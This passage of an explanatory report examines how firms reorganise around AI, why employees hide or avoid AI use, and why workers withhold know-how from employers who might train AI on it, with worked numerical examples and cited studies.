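Technical staff working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used AI. An engineer who had never priced a product could ask the model about shelf price and rival brands instead of finding a colleague to ask. People using AI also reported more positive feelings about the work.

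The experiment doesn't show that the company could halve its development staff, because it stopped at proposals and no one knows how the products would have sold. AI improved the ideas people started with, but human judgement still helped in choosing among them. The engineer with AI also had colleagues nearby, and a model's general knowledge of pricing can't replace someone who remembers why a retailer refused the last product. A safer conclusion is that AI could reduce handovers. If one person can prepare a balanced first proposal, the two departments can meet once to choose among several, instead of passing a single draft back and forth.

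### Changing who does what

Firms founded around AI have no old departments to reorganise, so they show how a redesigned firm might look. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared such start-ups with others in the same industry and funding cohort. The AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees. Engineers' share of staff was 13% larger, and the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% smaller. Investors valued these firms about as highly as the others, or about a third more per employee.

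Kim and Koning distinguish AI that changes how staff work from AI inside the product, and find that AI inside the product is the main way these firms grow without large teams. Meyer's *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped* gives FazeShift as an example. A traditional supplier of payment-collection software would need people to handle each customer's exceptions. FazeShift's agents do that work, so the company never built a department for it.

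Valuation is a poor measure of output, especially when investors are enthusiastic about AI. Some of the start-ups' work has also moved to the companies that supply the models, much as it would to contractors. Founders who build around AI also differ from other founders. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that these start-ups' staff are more senior and more often from elite universities and Silicon Valley. Such people might do well with any technology.

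Marsal and Perkowski (2025), in *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, randomly gave employees of Slovakia's central bank access to generative AI for tasks like those in their jobs. Most did better and faster work. People in routine jobs gained most, but AI helped least with routine tasks, so the staff who benefit most from the tool spend their days on the work where it is least useful.

Suppose a junior claims handler can settle either 20 simple claims or five disputed ones a day, and a disputed claim is worth three simple ones. The handler should do simple claims, since five disputed ones are worth only 15 simple ones. If AI raises the figures to 22 simple claims or ten disputed ones, staying on simple claims raises output by 10%, while moving to disputed claims raises it by 50%, to the equivalent of 30 simple claims. The move makes sense if the office has a backlog of disputed claims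 and other staff or software can take over the simple ones.

Marsal and Perkowski simulated this kind of reassignment across the bank and estimated that it would raise output by 7.3%, on top of the gain from using the tool with everyone in their present roles. The bank did not move anyone, so the cost of retraining and the staff's willingness to change jobs remain unknown. The estimated gain is still more than twice the share of working time that Danish chatbot users said they saved, and achieving it would not require a better model.

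### What reorganising costs

Reorganising work around AI takes time, and the new arrangement may perform worse even when the AI is good. *The Cybernetic Teammate* cites a laboratory study in which AI did a task better than people, but teams that included it did worse overall because members trusted each other less and coordinated badly. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard also warns that a company can commit too early to one AI supplier, which may not be the right one six months later.

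Security and liability matter most to firms that hold other people's money or confidential information. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025) reports that central bankers fear a security breach more than they fear errors, and one warned that a leak of data on reserves would be a political problem as well as an operational one. Finance Finland's *Not a silver bullet for productivity* reports that Finnish financial firms want clear rules on which data staff may put into AI, how to check the results and who is responsible for them. Responsibility is harder to assign once the work is reorganised. A claims handler who drafts a letter with a chatbot still signs it, but if software handles a claim from arrival to payment, the firm has to name someone responsible for a wrong refusal, and that person will want the power to stop the process.

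Managers can lose authority as well as time. Gamma's new way of working removed the handovers between product management, design, engineering and testing, and in a large company each of those functions may have its own head, budget and right of approval. AI-native firms have a smaller share of managers, which suggests that some of these posts would go. The start-up experiment is weak evidence of how managers would react, because a firm of four has hardly any. In a large firm, the department head who knows the process best may also have the most to lose from an accurate map of it. The decision to redesign therefore has to come from someone with authority over every department involved, who can say beforehand what will happen to the managers whose approval is no longer needed.

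## Why employees avoid AI or conceal that they use it

Like department heads, employees can have something to lose from an accurate map of the work. Some avoid AI, and others use it without saying so. Either way, the firm pays for the tool and cannot find the result. The polling company Gallup found that 49% of American workers never used AI in their role in the last quarter of 2025, though AI would help little in some of their jobs.

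Employees mostly give one of four reasons: they doubt the tool, fear looking incompetent, fear losing their job or getting more work, or don't know what the rules allow. A manager can partly tell these reasons apart by when people use AI and when they admit to it.

### Doubt about the tool

Employees who doubt an AI tool use it little even when nobody is watching. A claims handler who has found a wrong policy limit in an AI draft may go back to writing letters without AI, and would probably explain why if asked. But in Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), 26% of respondents said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. Pride was the most common reason for limiting AI use, at 39%, ahead of distrust of its accuracy at 33%, so people don't always refuse AI because they doubt its quality.

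Some distrust of AI is justified. A handler who wants to be right as often as possible should accept an AI's answer only when it is more likely to be right than their own. If the AI is right 85% of the time on a certain kind of question, a handler who is 70% sure of their own answer should accept the AI's. If the AI is right only 60% of the time on disputed claims, the same handler should overrule it. The consultants who followed GPT-4 on a problem it got wrong did worse than colleagues who had no AI, so a firm that persuaded every doubter to use AI for everything would lose some good judgement.

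### Being seen to rely on AI

To separate doubt about the tool from worry about appearances, Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, kept the tool the same and changed who could see people using it. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. One later withdrew their data.

Each freelancer earned $10 for sorting 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck". After choosing a category for each picture, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that a personnel specialist would score them, and that the firm would invite 30% of them back to do the same work for double the pay.

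Almog randomly divided the freelancers into three groups. The first learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The second learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The third was told the same thing, and also that the specialist had been assured of their good record on Upwork. All the freelancers knew that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Because the number of return offers was fixed, using the AI could not reduce the work available, so fear of replacement is unlikely to explain the results.

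Freelancers whose reliance on AI was visible switched to its answer on 26.2% of the pictures, compared with 30.5% for those whose reliance was private. Those whose reliance was visible were also less accurate, at 76.4% against 79.1%. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 56% of the time, compared with 64% for the private group.

Freelancers whose reliance on the AI was visible did no better than chance at choosing which of its advice to ignore. They spent about two seconds longer on each first choice than the private group, but those choices were no more accurate. When Almog took the private group's results and cancelled 14% of their switches at random, the AI's help raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points it added for the visible group. No freelancer working alone was more accurate than the AI, and accepting every recommendation would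 have given 85% accuracy, well above either group's average.

Freelancers who were reassured that the specialist had heard about their good record still relied on AI as little as the others whose reliance was visible. Many of them said the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

Almog then let the freelancers choose a sentence for the public feedback that future clients would see. It could praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of those who had been told that the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more than average. Freelancers in the second group seem to have worried that relying on AI would make them look unsure of themselves.

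They had some reason to worry, because they penalised AI use themselves. Almog asked 93 of the returning freelancers, all from the groups with visible reliance, to rate 20 profiles of other workers, and paid them partly according to how accurate a highly rated worker was. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a rating by about 1 point, while an extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Raters may have thought that someone who reached 80% accuracy with little help was more skilled, even though workers would have the same AI in the next job.

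In Almog's model, such a penalty changes the best strategy for a worker who wants a high rating. Without it, the worker should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. A penalty of 0.36 lowers the cut-off to 0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49, so a worker who is 60% sure would keep their own answer, even though the AI's is much more likely to be right.

The workers did this half-hour job for a stranger. Almog thinks the effect would be larger in ordinary jobs, where nobody tells the evaluator to look only at accuracy. It could also be smaller, because a manager who has worked with a handler for ten years has plenty of other evidence about them.

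### How people judge colleagues who use AI

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found a similar penalty in four experiments with 4,439 people. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary software dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, more replaceable and less competent, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*).

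In the second, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who got help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less independent than the other two groups. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference.

In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers knew that their own pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Those who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often preferred daily users. In the last experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, and AI users even seemed slightly better suited to the job.

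Reif told Dolan that the judges were reporting first impressions of people they had never met, so the penalty may be weaker between colleagues. But it also appears when people judge actual work. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers identical code and varied only whether they said an engineer had used AI to write it. Reviewers who believed that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower. Unlike in Reif's study, the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

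These penalties may not last. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that once AI is standard practice, colleagues will infer less about a person from their use of it. If frequent users keep preferring colleagues who also use it, the penalty could reverse as more managers adopt AI. For now, a handler may use AI at home but write without it at the office, and a manager who sees only the office work would wrongly conclude that the handler doubts the tool.

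### Losing the job or getting more work

A handler who fears for their job or expects a higher target may use AI and hide the time it saves, so this is the hardest of the four reasons to detect. In Ivanti's *Reshaping Flexible Work* (2025), 52% of office workers agreed that their employer gives them more work when they work more efficiently.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 people in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. On average, American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Those who used it at work said 25%, and those who did not said 18%. The economists asked AI users this question from the second wave on but asked everyone only in the last wave, so the figure for non-users comes from that wave alone.

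A minority of very worried people raises these averages. Among AI users, 40% put the chance below 5%, while 10% put it above 50%. Within the same broad occupation, each extra ten hours of AI use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher. People who used AI for writing tended to be less afraid than those who used it for programming or designing technology, perhaps because the second group saw it doing the core of their job. This is a problem for employers, because the staff who could teach others the most about AI may also be the most afraid of it.

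Hartley and colleagues found no clear rise in layoffs up to late 2025 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Workers who expect layoffs may be wrong, or they may be noticing early signs of them. Either way, they decide what to reveal about their AI use based on what they expect to happen.

Surveys disagree about how often employees hide their AI use because they fear losing their jobs. Among those who did so in Ivanti's survey, 36% liked having a "secret advantage", 30% feared that their job might be cut and 27% did not want others to question their ability. In a survey for the software company Slingshot, 24% cited job security, according to BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears*. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, cites ResumeBuilder's survey of 1,000 American employees. Among workers anxious about layoffs who had used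 AI to take over a colleague's tasks, about 63% had never told their manager. The figure was 74% where the company had already laid people off. This comparison is only suggestive, because it comes from a vendor's blog and companies with layoffs differ in other ways too.

### Unclear rules

People who don't know whether they may use an AI tool often use it without telling anyone. The usual sign is that they do work tasks on a personal account. In Ivanti's survey, 46% of office workers said their employer had not provided some or all of the AI tools they used. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, reports that some British workers pay for the tools themselves.

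Many firms have given staff little guidance on AI. A Gallup poll reported in *AI at Work, Quantified* found that only about a quarter of companies have a clear AI strategy. Anseel writes in *Why your colleagues stay silent about their ChatGPT use* that companies talk about privacy and security in a threatening tone and often recommend a "safe" tool that is less capable than the one staff have at home.

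Uncertainty about the rules is the easiest of the four reasons to test. The firm can publish a short list of permitted tools and the data staff may put into them. If people then start talking about how they use AI, that uncertainty was keeping them quiet. If they don't, they probably have one of the other reasons.

### How many people hide their AI use

Estimates of how many workers use AI against their employer's wishes range from almost one in ten to two in three. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that almost one in ten British workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. Office workers probably use AI more than workers in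 general, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points.

The reported percentage of employees who hide their AI use often describes a smaller group than the headline suggests. Ivanti, which sells software to IT departments, surveyed more than 6,000 office workers through a recruited panel in February 2025 and did not weight the answers to match the workforce. It found that 32% of those who used generative AI at work kept it secret. Since 42% of office workers used it, about 13% of all office workers were using it secretly. But *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses* (Braun, 2025) reported the 32% as nearly one-third of workers.

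Other surveys count more than deliberate concealment. The consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people worldwide, and Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI* reports that 57% of employees admitted to hiding their AI use and presenting AI-generated content as their own, which are two different acts. Cornerstone, which sells training technology, surveyed workers in Britain, and HRreview's *Most workers 'hide their AI use as training gap widens'* reports that 81% of weekly users did not always disclose their use. That would include anyone who failed to mention it once. In Slingshot's survey of 500 people, 45% kept quiet about AI, but BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that many older workers saw no need to mention it.

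Most of these sponsors sell software, training or advice that looks more necessary if the problem is large. The survey estimates could still be too low, because someone who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it from a researcher. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) tested this in *Underreporting of AI use* by asking 338 university students about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. When the researchers asked other students to explain the gap, most cited shame and fear of seeming unable to do the work.

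Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, but the broadcaster KQED notes that the students may have overestimated how much their peers use AI. Teachers also often forbid students to use it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says that people in a workplace that encourages AI could instead overstate their use.

Concealment may be declining. According to Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026), the share of American workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. WalkMe, which ran the survey, sells AI software to companies, but because it ran the survey in both years, the decline is probably more reliable than either year's percentage.

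### What concealment costs

A useful method helps a firm little if only one person uses it. Suppose a claims handler finds a way of using AI that cuts the time for a claim from 60 minutes to 54. An office of ten saves 10% of its time if everyone adopts the method, but only 1% if the handler keeps it private. *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you* (Cawley, 2026) reports on workers who keep their prompting methods private to protect their edge. People also withhold knowledge unrelated to AI, for some of the same reasons.

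Hidden use also leads firms to underestimate AI's gains. Suppose AI raises a claims handler's output by 20%, and a manager compares ten official users with ten colleagues, four of whom secretly use AI and hand in the extra claims they complete. The colleagues' average output is 8% higher than it would be without AI, so the manager measures a gain of only 11% (1.20 ÷ 1.08). If the official users hide the time they save, the manager may measure no gain and cancel the licences.

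In both cases the firm loses its best source of information about where AI helps, the employees who have been quietly trying it. It also loses some control over quality and security. A supervisor who doesn't know that AI wrote a letter won't look for the mistakes AI tends to make, and Udinmwen reports that workers admit to putting confidential data into public tools.

### Why tracking use can backfire

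Firms can respond by monitoring and rewarding AI use, and Hartley and colleagues note that they increasingly consider it in annual reviews. But staff can meet a usage target by asking a chatbot to rewrite emails that were already fine. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that people feel they must display AI use even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped.

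Almog's model implies that rewarding AI use lowers accuracy, just as penalising it does. If the AI is right 85% of the time, workers with no bonus or penalty take its answer when they are less than 85% sure of their own. A bonus worth as much to them as 10 percentage points of accuracy raises that cut-off to 95%, so a worker who is 90% sure of their own answer will drop it for the AI's. Accuracy is highest when the evaluator ignores reliance on AI.

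A claims office could therefore count each handler's correct decisions per hour and record AI use only for the whole team. Nobody would then have a reason to use or avoid the tool just for appearances. This would do less to reassure handlers who fear that a better team figure will lead to job cuts, because that fear depends on whether they trust their employer.

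## Why employees withhold what they know

Workers hid better methods from their employers long before AI. Many earned a piece rate, a fixed sum for each item they made. A pieceworker who finds a faster method earns more at first, but once the employer notices, it can lower the rate, and the worker has to keep up the new speed to earn the old wage. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because demands go up and do not come back down.

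### Why a faster method can be worth hiding

Suppose a factory pays $2 a bracket and a machinist makes 100 brackets a day, earning $200. The machinist then builds a clamp that allows 150 brackets a day with no extra effort, and uses it openly to earn $300 a day. After 20 working days, the employer retimes the job and cuts the rate to $1.33, so that 150 brackets again earn about $200. The machinist has gained $2,000 in total, and colleagues without the clamp now earn only $133 a day. If the machinist had used the clamp in secret and still handed in 100 brackets a day, the pay would have stayed at $200 and a third of each day would have been free.

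The firm loses from the secret too. Suppose it keeps $1 on each bracket after wages and materials, or $100 a day. A machinist who believed a promise never to cut the rate would make 150 brackets for $300, and the firm would keep $150. But a firm that knows about the clamp can cut the rate and keep about $250, so the machinist has good reason to doubt the promise.

The economist Robert Gibbons set out this argument formally in 1987. It assumes that employers cannot commit to future rates, as Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. Edward Lazear had argued in 1986 that employers who can commit to future rates can set them so that workers have no reason to hold back.

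*Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers* (1931), by Stanley Mathewson, described workers holding back output in American workplaces without unions, so union rules cannot be the whole explanation. The sociologist Donald Roy observed the same practice while working as a drill operator in a machine shop in the 1940s. His 1952 article described operators who stopped at an informal ceiling on their earnings when a job had a generous rate, because they expected that earning more would lead management to retime the job and cut the rate. When the rate was poor, they worked slowly, since they would get their guaranteed hourly wage anyway. Managers therefore couldn't learn from the shop's output records how fast the operators could work.

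Some workers held back because they feared running out of work. Marty Manley, a former machinist writing for American Compass, recalls a shop steward at a Westinghouse defence plant who advised new staff to "make the work last" and warned that automation would kill union jobs. Manley says the argument that higher output could fund higher pay persuaded the steward and other sceptics to accept the new machines. He credits the trust among the workers and their strong union. This is one person's memory of one shop, but unlike the machinist with the clamp, the workers there had some means of making their employer pay more.

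Salaried staff face the same problem when their employer sets targets. If a claims handler finds a way to settle 12 claims a day instead of 10, the employer may raise the target to 12 by the next quarter. In Ivanti's survey, about half of office workers said working more efficiently got them more work.

### A better way to cut footballs

Workers can also discourage an employer from using a method that somebody else invented. Atkin and colleagues found a case in Sialkot, Pakistan, where 135 firms made about 30 million footballs a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which a cutter stamps out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Hexagons fit together with little waste, but experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24% of each sheet when cutting pentagons.

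The researchers designed a die that packs the pentagons more closely, raising the number per sheet from about 250 to more than 270. It cut a typical firm's total costs by about 1%, a useful saving when profit margins are around 8%, and the firm would recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They expected nearly all the firms to use it, and planned to study how the idea spread to competitors. Fifteen months later only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

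The die worked, but it slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece. The researchers made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that cutting pentagons would take twice as long. Pentagons account for about a third of cutting time, so each ball would take a third longer to cut, and a cutter whose piece rate stayed the same would earn 25% less per hour. The owner would get all the savings on materials.

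Owners who had not adopted the die most often told the researchers that employees had resisted it. Some cutters had misled owners about how useful it was. One firm that had not received a free die bought 40 of them. It paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, so they lost nothing by working more slowly.

Compensating the cutters would have been cheap. Their wages were less than half a percent of a typical firm's costs. Even in a bad case, paying them for the extra time would have added about 0.15% to costs, compared with a saving of about 1% on materials.

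In September 2013 the researchers therefore ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the original group still in business. They reminded all the firms of the die's benefits. In 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner. In those firms they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, roughly a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die. Printers also had to adjust slightly to the new panels. Together, the payments were less than the typical firm would save in a month with the die.

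Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the firms offered the payments (38%) had adopted it, and none of those that received only the reminder had. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 26 firms, and the owners offered payments had also heard an explanation that the others had not. Atkin and colleagues argue that neither the extra attention nor the money alone can explain the result, because adopting the die had always cost little.

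The firms could have offered such a payment themselves. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either had not thought of it or found that changing a customary pay scheme was not worth the trouble.

The cutters had much less to fear than many people who work with AI. Using the die took slightly more labour, so it threatened their hourly pay but not their jobs. A month's earnings may be enough to make up for a slow start with a new tool, but a claims handler who expects to lose their job after explaining how to do it would want much more.

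### When the record of the work can do the work

An owner in Sialkot had to ask the cutter whether the die was any good, but an employer that records its staff can learn some things without asking. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) argue in *Labor as Capital* that firms have traditionally had to rent expertise by paying skilled people for as long as they needed them. If a firm trains AI on recordings of those people's calls, screens and documents, it owns a version of their skill that it can copy.

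*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) calls this process expertise capture and points out that the captured expertise may remain usable after the worker has left. Its example is Meta, which has recorded employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* that employees there objected.

Cullen and colleagues tested how people respond when they learn that AI can be trained on their work. The March 2026 version of their paper reports an experiment with 971 people who take paid surveys on Prolific. Half, chosen at random, watched a video explaining that developers can train AI on records of people's work, including their survey answers. The rest watched a similar video that left this out. The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey data. In the informed group, 41% refused,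 compared with 25% of the others. The informed group was also less willing to take future surveys at their usual pay. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the study.

These people were turning down money, so the result is stronger evidence than a statement of intent. But the size of the effect depends on the question. In the September 2025 draft of the paper, a separate survey of 1,039 employed Americans used similar videos and asked whether the researchers could use that day's answers to develop AI. Only about 5% of the control group refused, compared with about 8% of those who had learned how AI is trained.

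In the earlier survey, more than 80% of people said that in their main jobs they knew things about dealing with clients that their employer had not written down. Learning about AI training raised the share unwilling to share work information from about 13% to 17%, averaged across several kinds of information, and the share unwilling to document their work in detail from 10% to 14%. It did not clearly make people more likely to say they would work more slowly or less well under monitoring, although there was weaker evidence that they would avoid channels their employer could see. Most people were still willing to share, whether or not they had learned about AI training.

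### How both sides can end up worse off

Cullen and colleagues explain withholding with a model in which a firm employs several people over two periods. In the first period, each worker decides how much of their know-how to use where the firm can record it. The firm trains an AI on the records. In the second period, the firm and the workers bargain over pay again, and neither side can bind itself in advance to what it will accept. A worker's pay is then

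pay = γ × (θ − α)

where θ is what the worker can produce, α is what the firm could produce in that job with the AI if the worker left, and γ is the worker's share of the difference, from 0 to 1. If α is larger than θ, pay is zero. Without AI, α is zero and the worker gets γ × θ. Whatever a worker reveals in the first period can raise α, the firm's fallback, and so lower the worker's later pay.

The workers can protect that pay by holding back, but this lowers output in the first period. Suppose a claims office has three experienced handlers, who each produce 100 units a year, and three new ones, who each produce 40. The handlers and the firm split the value equally, so γ is one half. An AI trained on the full records of any one experienced handler could produce 60 units in any of the six jobs. If all three experienced handlers leave their best methods out of their records, each produces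 only 80 units in the first year and the AI is useless.

| Who controls the records | Output, year 1 | Output, year 2 | Handlers' pay, both years | Firm's share, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use them for AI | 420 | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| The firm, and handlers don't know | 420 | 480 | 270 | 630 |
| The firm, and handlers hold back | 360 | 420 | 390 | 390 |
| Each handler individually | 420 | 480 | 270 | 630 |
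| The handlers together | 420 | 480 | 450 | 450 |

If using the records for AI is banned, the office produces 420 units each year, which the firm and the handlers split equally. If the firm owns the records and the handlers don't know what it will do with them, they share everything they know. In the second year, the AI raises output in the three new handlers' jobs from 40 units to 60. But an experienced handler's pay falls from 50 to 20, which is half the difference between the 100 units the handler produces and the 60 the firm could produce without them. The new handlers get nothing, because the firm could produce all 60 units in their jobs without them.

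Once the experienced handlers understand this, they hold back. The office loses 60 units of output in the first year and gains nothing from AI in the second. The handlers and the firm each end up with 390, less than either would have had under a ban. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a firm can sometimes do better by committing not to train AI on its workers' data.

Holding back works here only if all three experienced handlers do it. If one shares everything, the AI learns the methods anyway and the other two gain nothing by keeping quiet. In the wider model too, the more colleagues have already revealed, the less a worker's own records further reduce that worker's pay. Handlers who want to hold back therefore have a reason to pressure each other, as the steward in Manley's machine shop did.

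### Who should own the records

Participants in the 2025 survey who had learned about AI training liked individual ownership best. It would let each worker either refuse the employer use of their data or negotiate a price for it. Support was 64% or 70% (the draft gives both figures), compared with about 46% each for a ban and for collective ownership. Most people would not give up any pay to get the policy they liked.

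In the example, handlers who own their records individually have no reason to hold back, because they can withdraw their records if they fall out with the firm. But the handlers get only 270, much less than under a ban. If one experienced handler refuses to sell, the AI can learn the same methods from the other two, so the firm loses nothing and has no need to pay for consent. Each sale also strengthens the firm's position against everyone else.

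The result depends on how easily one person's records can replace another's. Suppose only one handler knows the methods the AI needs. If that handler refused, the firm would not have the AI, and the handler's second-year pay would be 80 instead of 20. Individual ownership is therefore worth most to people who know things their colleagues don't. Cullen and colleagues also note that a firm might pay a worker with crucial knowledge more in the first period, enough to make up for lower pay later.

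Collective ownership gives the handlers the best result in the example. When they bargain as one group, the firm would have neither staff nor AI without an agreement, so the two sides split the whole second-year output of 480. Each side ends up with 450 in total, more than under a ban. The firm would still prefer individual ownership, which gives it 630. A separate payment to each worker for their data may therefore be a worse offer than it seems.

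This comparison leaves out some difficulties. The three experienced handlers supply everything the AI learns but make up only half the group, so they might object to an equal split. Cullen and colleagues expect this kind of conflict within unions. The records also contain the firm's client information, and its equipment helped produce them, so it is hard to say which part belongs to the workers.

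The model also simplifies the job market and the technology. It assumes that workers who leave the firm earn nothing, so the AI can push their pay down to zero. If a rival insurer would pay an experienced handler 45, the firm could not cut the handler's pay to 20. The model also assumes that the AI only replaces what workers would otherwise have produced, without making anyone better at their job. If it helped experienced handlers settle more claims, they might gain from it even if the firm owned the records.

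The model also assumes that the AI can learn the work only from these employees. If a supplier can train it on another company's staff, or if it can work out the methods itself, withholding knowledge doesn't protect them. This is becoming more likely as AI improves. The argument therefore applies best to knowledge specific to one place, such as which garage pads its repair bills.

### Do people hold back at work?

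An online survey could overstate or understate how often employees withhold what they know. Someone who turns down $10 on Prolific doesn't have to explain the decision to a manager. An AI that imitates survey-takers also directly threatens that person's income from surveys, while few office workers know whether their records will train an AI. On the other hand, an employee who expects to lose a career has much more at stake than someone who sells survey answers.

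Song and colleagues studied tasks closer to ordinary work. They recruited 61 full-time professionals in personnel, marketing, sales and management, and gave each a simulated problem from their own field. Sales staff, for example, negotiated with a customer who wanted a larger discount than they were allowed to approve. Participants wrote what they would do and why, and discussed it with two simulated colleagues. An AI model then turned this material into reusable instructions, which participants could correct. The researchers told each participant, at random, that either human professionals or AI systems would reuse the instructions, and asked for permission to allow this.

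Of the 31 people asked to share with humans, 30 agreed (96.8%), compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share with AI (76.7%). The gap is large, but it would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if one more person in the AI group had agreed.

People asked to share their knowledge with humans tended to mention helping others, while those asked to share it with AI wrote more about losing control of it and being replaced. Participants who allowed AI to use their material were less likely to release their conversations than their decisions or reasoning, partly because the conversations contained sensitive information. They also worried that the AI would apply their advice in the wrong situation.

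Even so, three-quarters agreed to share with AI. Song and colleagues warn that people may be more willing in a paid study than at work, where they may also have less choice. But sharing can bring its own rewards. Earlier research links it to recognition, returned favours and the pleasure of helping, and participants in both groups said they enjoyed sharing knowledge. A senior handler who becomes the person everyone consults may gain more from that reputation than from secrecy. The model leaves out these rewards. In its first period, workers who reveal more gain only the effort they save by not hiding what they know.

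In *From Synergy to Strain*, Li, Liao and colleagues surveyed 348 employees of knowledge-intensive companies in China three times. They link working with AI to employees' fear for their jobs, and that fear to hiding knowledge. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* cites a survey of 311 Chinese employees in which those who were more aware of AI tended to hide more knowledge.

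Surveying people at several points in time helps establish what came first, but it can't rule out other causes. For example, a struggling company might adopt AI and make its staff anxious at the same time. The employees also reported their own behaviour, and some who hide knowledge won't admit it. In this research, "knowledge hiding" usually means refusing or evading a request from someone at work, often a colleague. An employee might answer colleagues' questions freely but keep the same knowledge out of the company's database, or do the reverse.

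Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025) describes a survey by the technology consultancy Adaptavist of 4,000 knowledge workers in Britain, the United States, Germany and Canada. In it, 35% said they held knowledge back to protect their jobs, and 38% were reluctant to train others in their own areas of strength. Workers in Mathewson's time would presumably have given similar answers, and without a comparable figure from before generative AI, the survey can't show how much of this AI has caused.

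Many employees cannot withhold the record of their work even if they want to. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way. Three-quarters of firms collected data through monitoring tools, and 90% of those, or roughly two-thirds of all firms, gave workers no way to opt out.

Still, most monitoring captures workers' results more fully than their methods. In the 2025 survey, 82% of workers believed their employer tracked their performance, but only 26% thought it took screenshots or recorded their screens. About 60% said they had useful work information in personal messages or in the history of their own AI accounts, where their employer couldn't see it. People who had learned about AI training seemed somewhat less willing to share these messages and histories.

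A claims system can log that an experienced handler sent a file back for a second inspection, whether or not the handler consents to the logging. But if the handler leaves the comment box empty, the log won't include the reason, and an AI trained on it would have to infer one.

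## Drawing out what experienced employees know

Even employees who want to share what they know leave much of it out, because long practice has made it automatic. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared each lesson with a list of the procedure's 46 steps, compiled from interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. These surgeons were trying to teach, so they presumably didn't leave things out on purpose.

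### Why experts' own rules fall short

In the 1980s many companies tried to build expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by following if-then rules. An insurer's system might have a rule to pay a claim if a pipe burst during a frost while the house was occupied. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on some cases and came back to ask about the ones it got wrong. Even then, the programs failed on cases that the specialist found easy. Computers could apply thousands of rules quickly, but getting the rules out of people was slow and expensive, a problem AI researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

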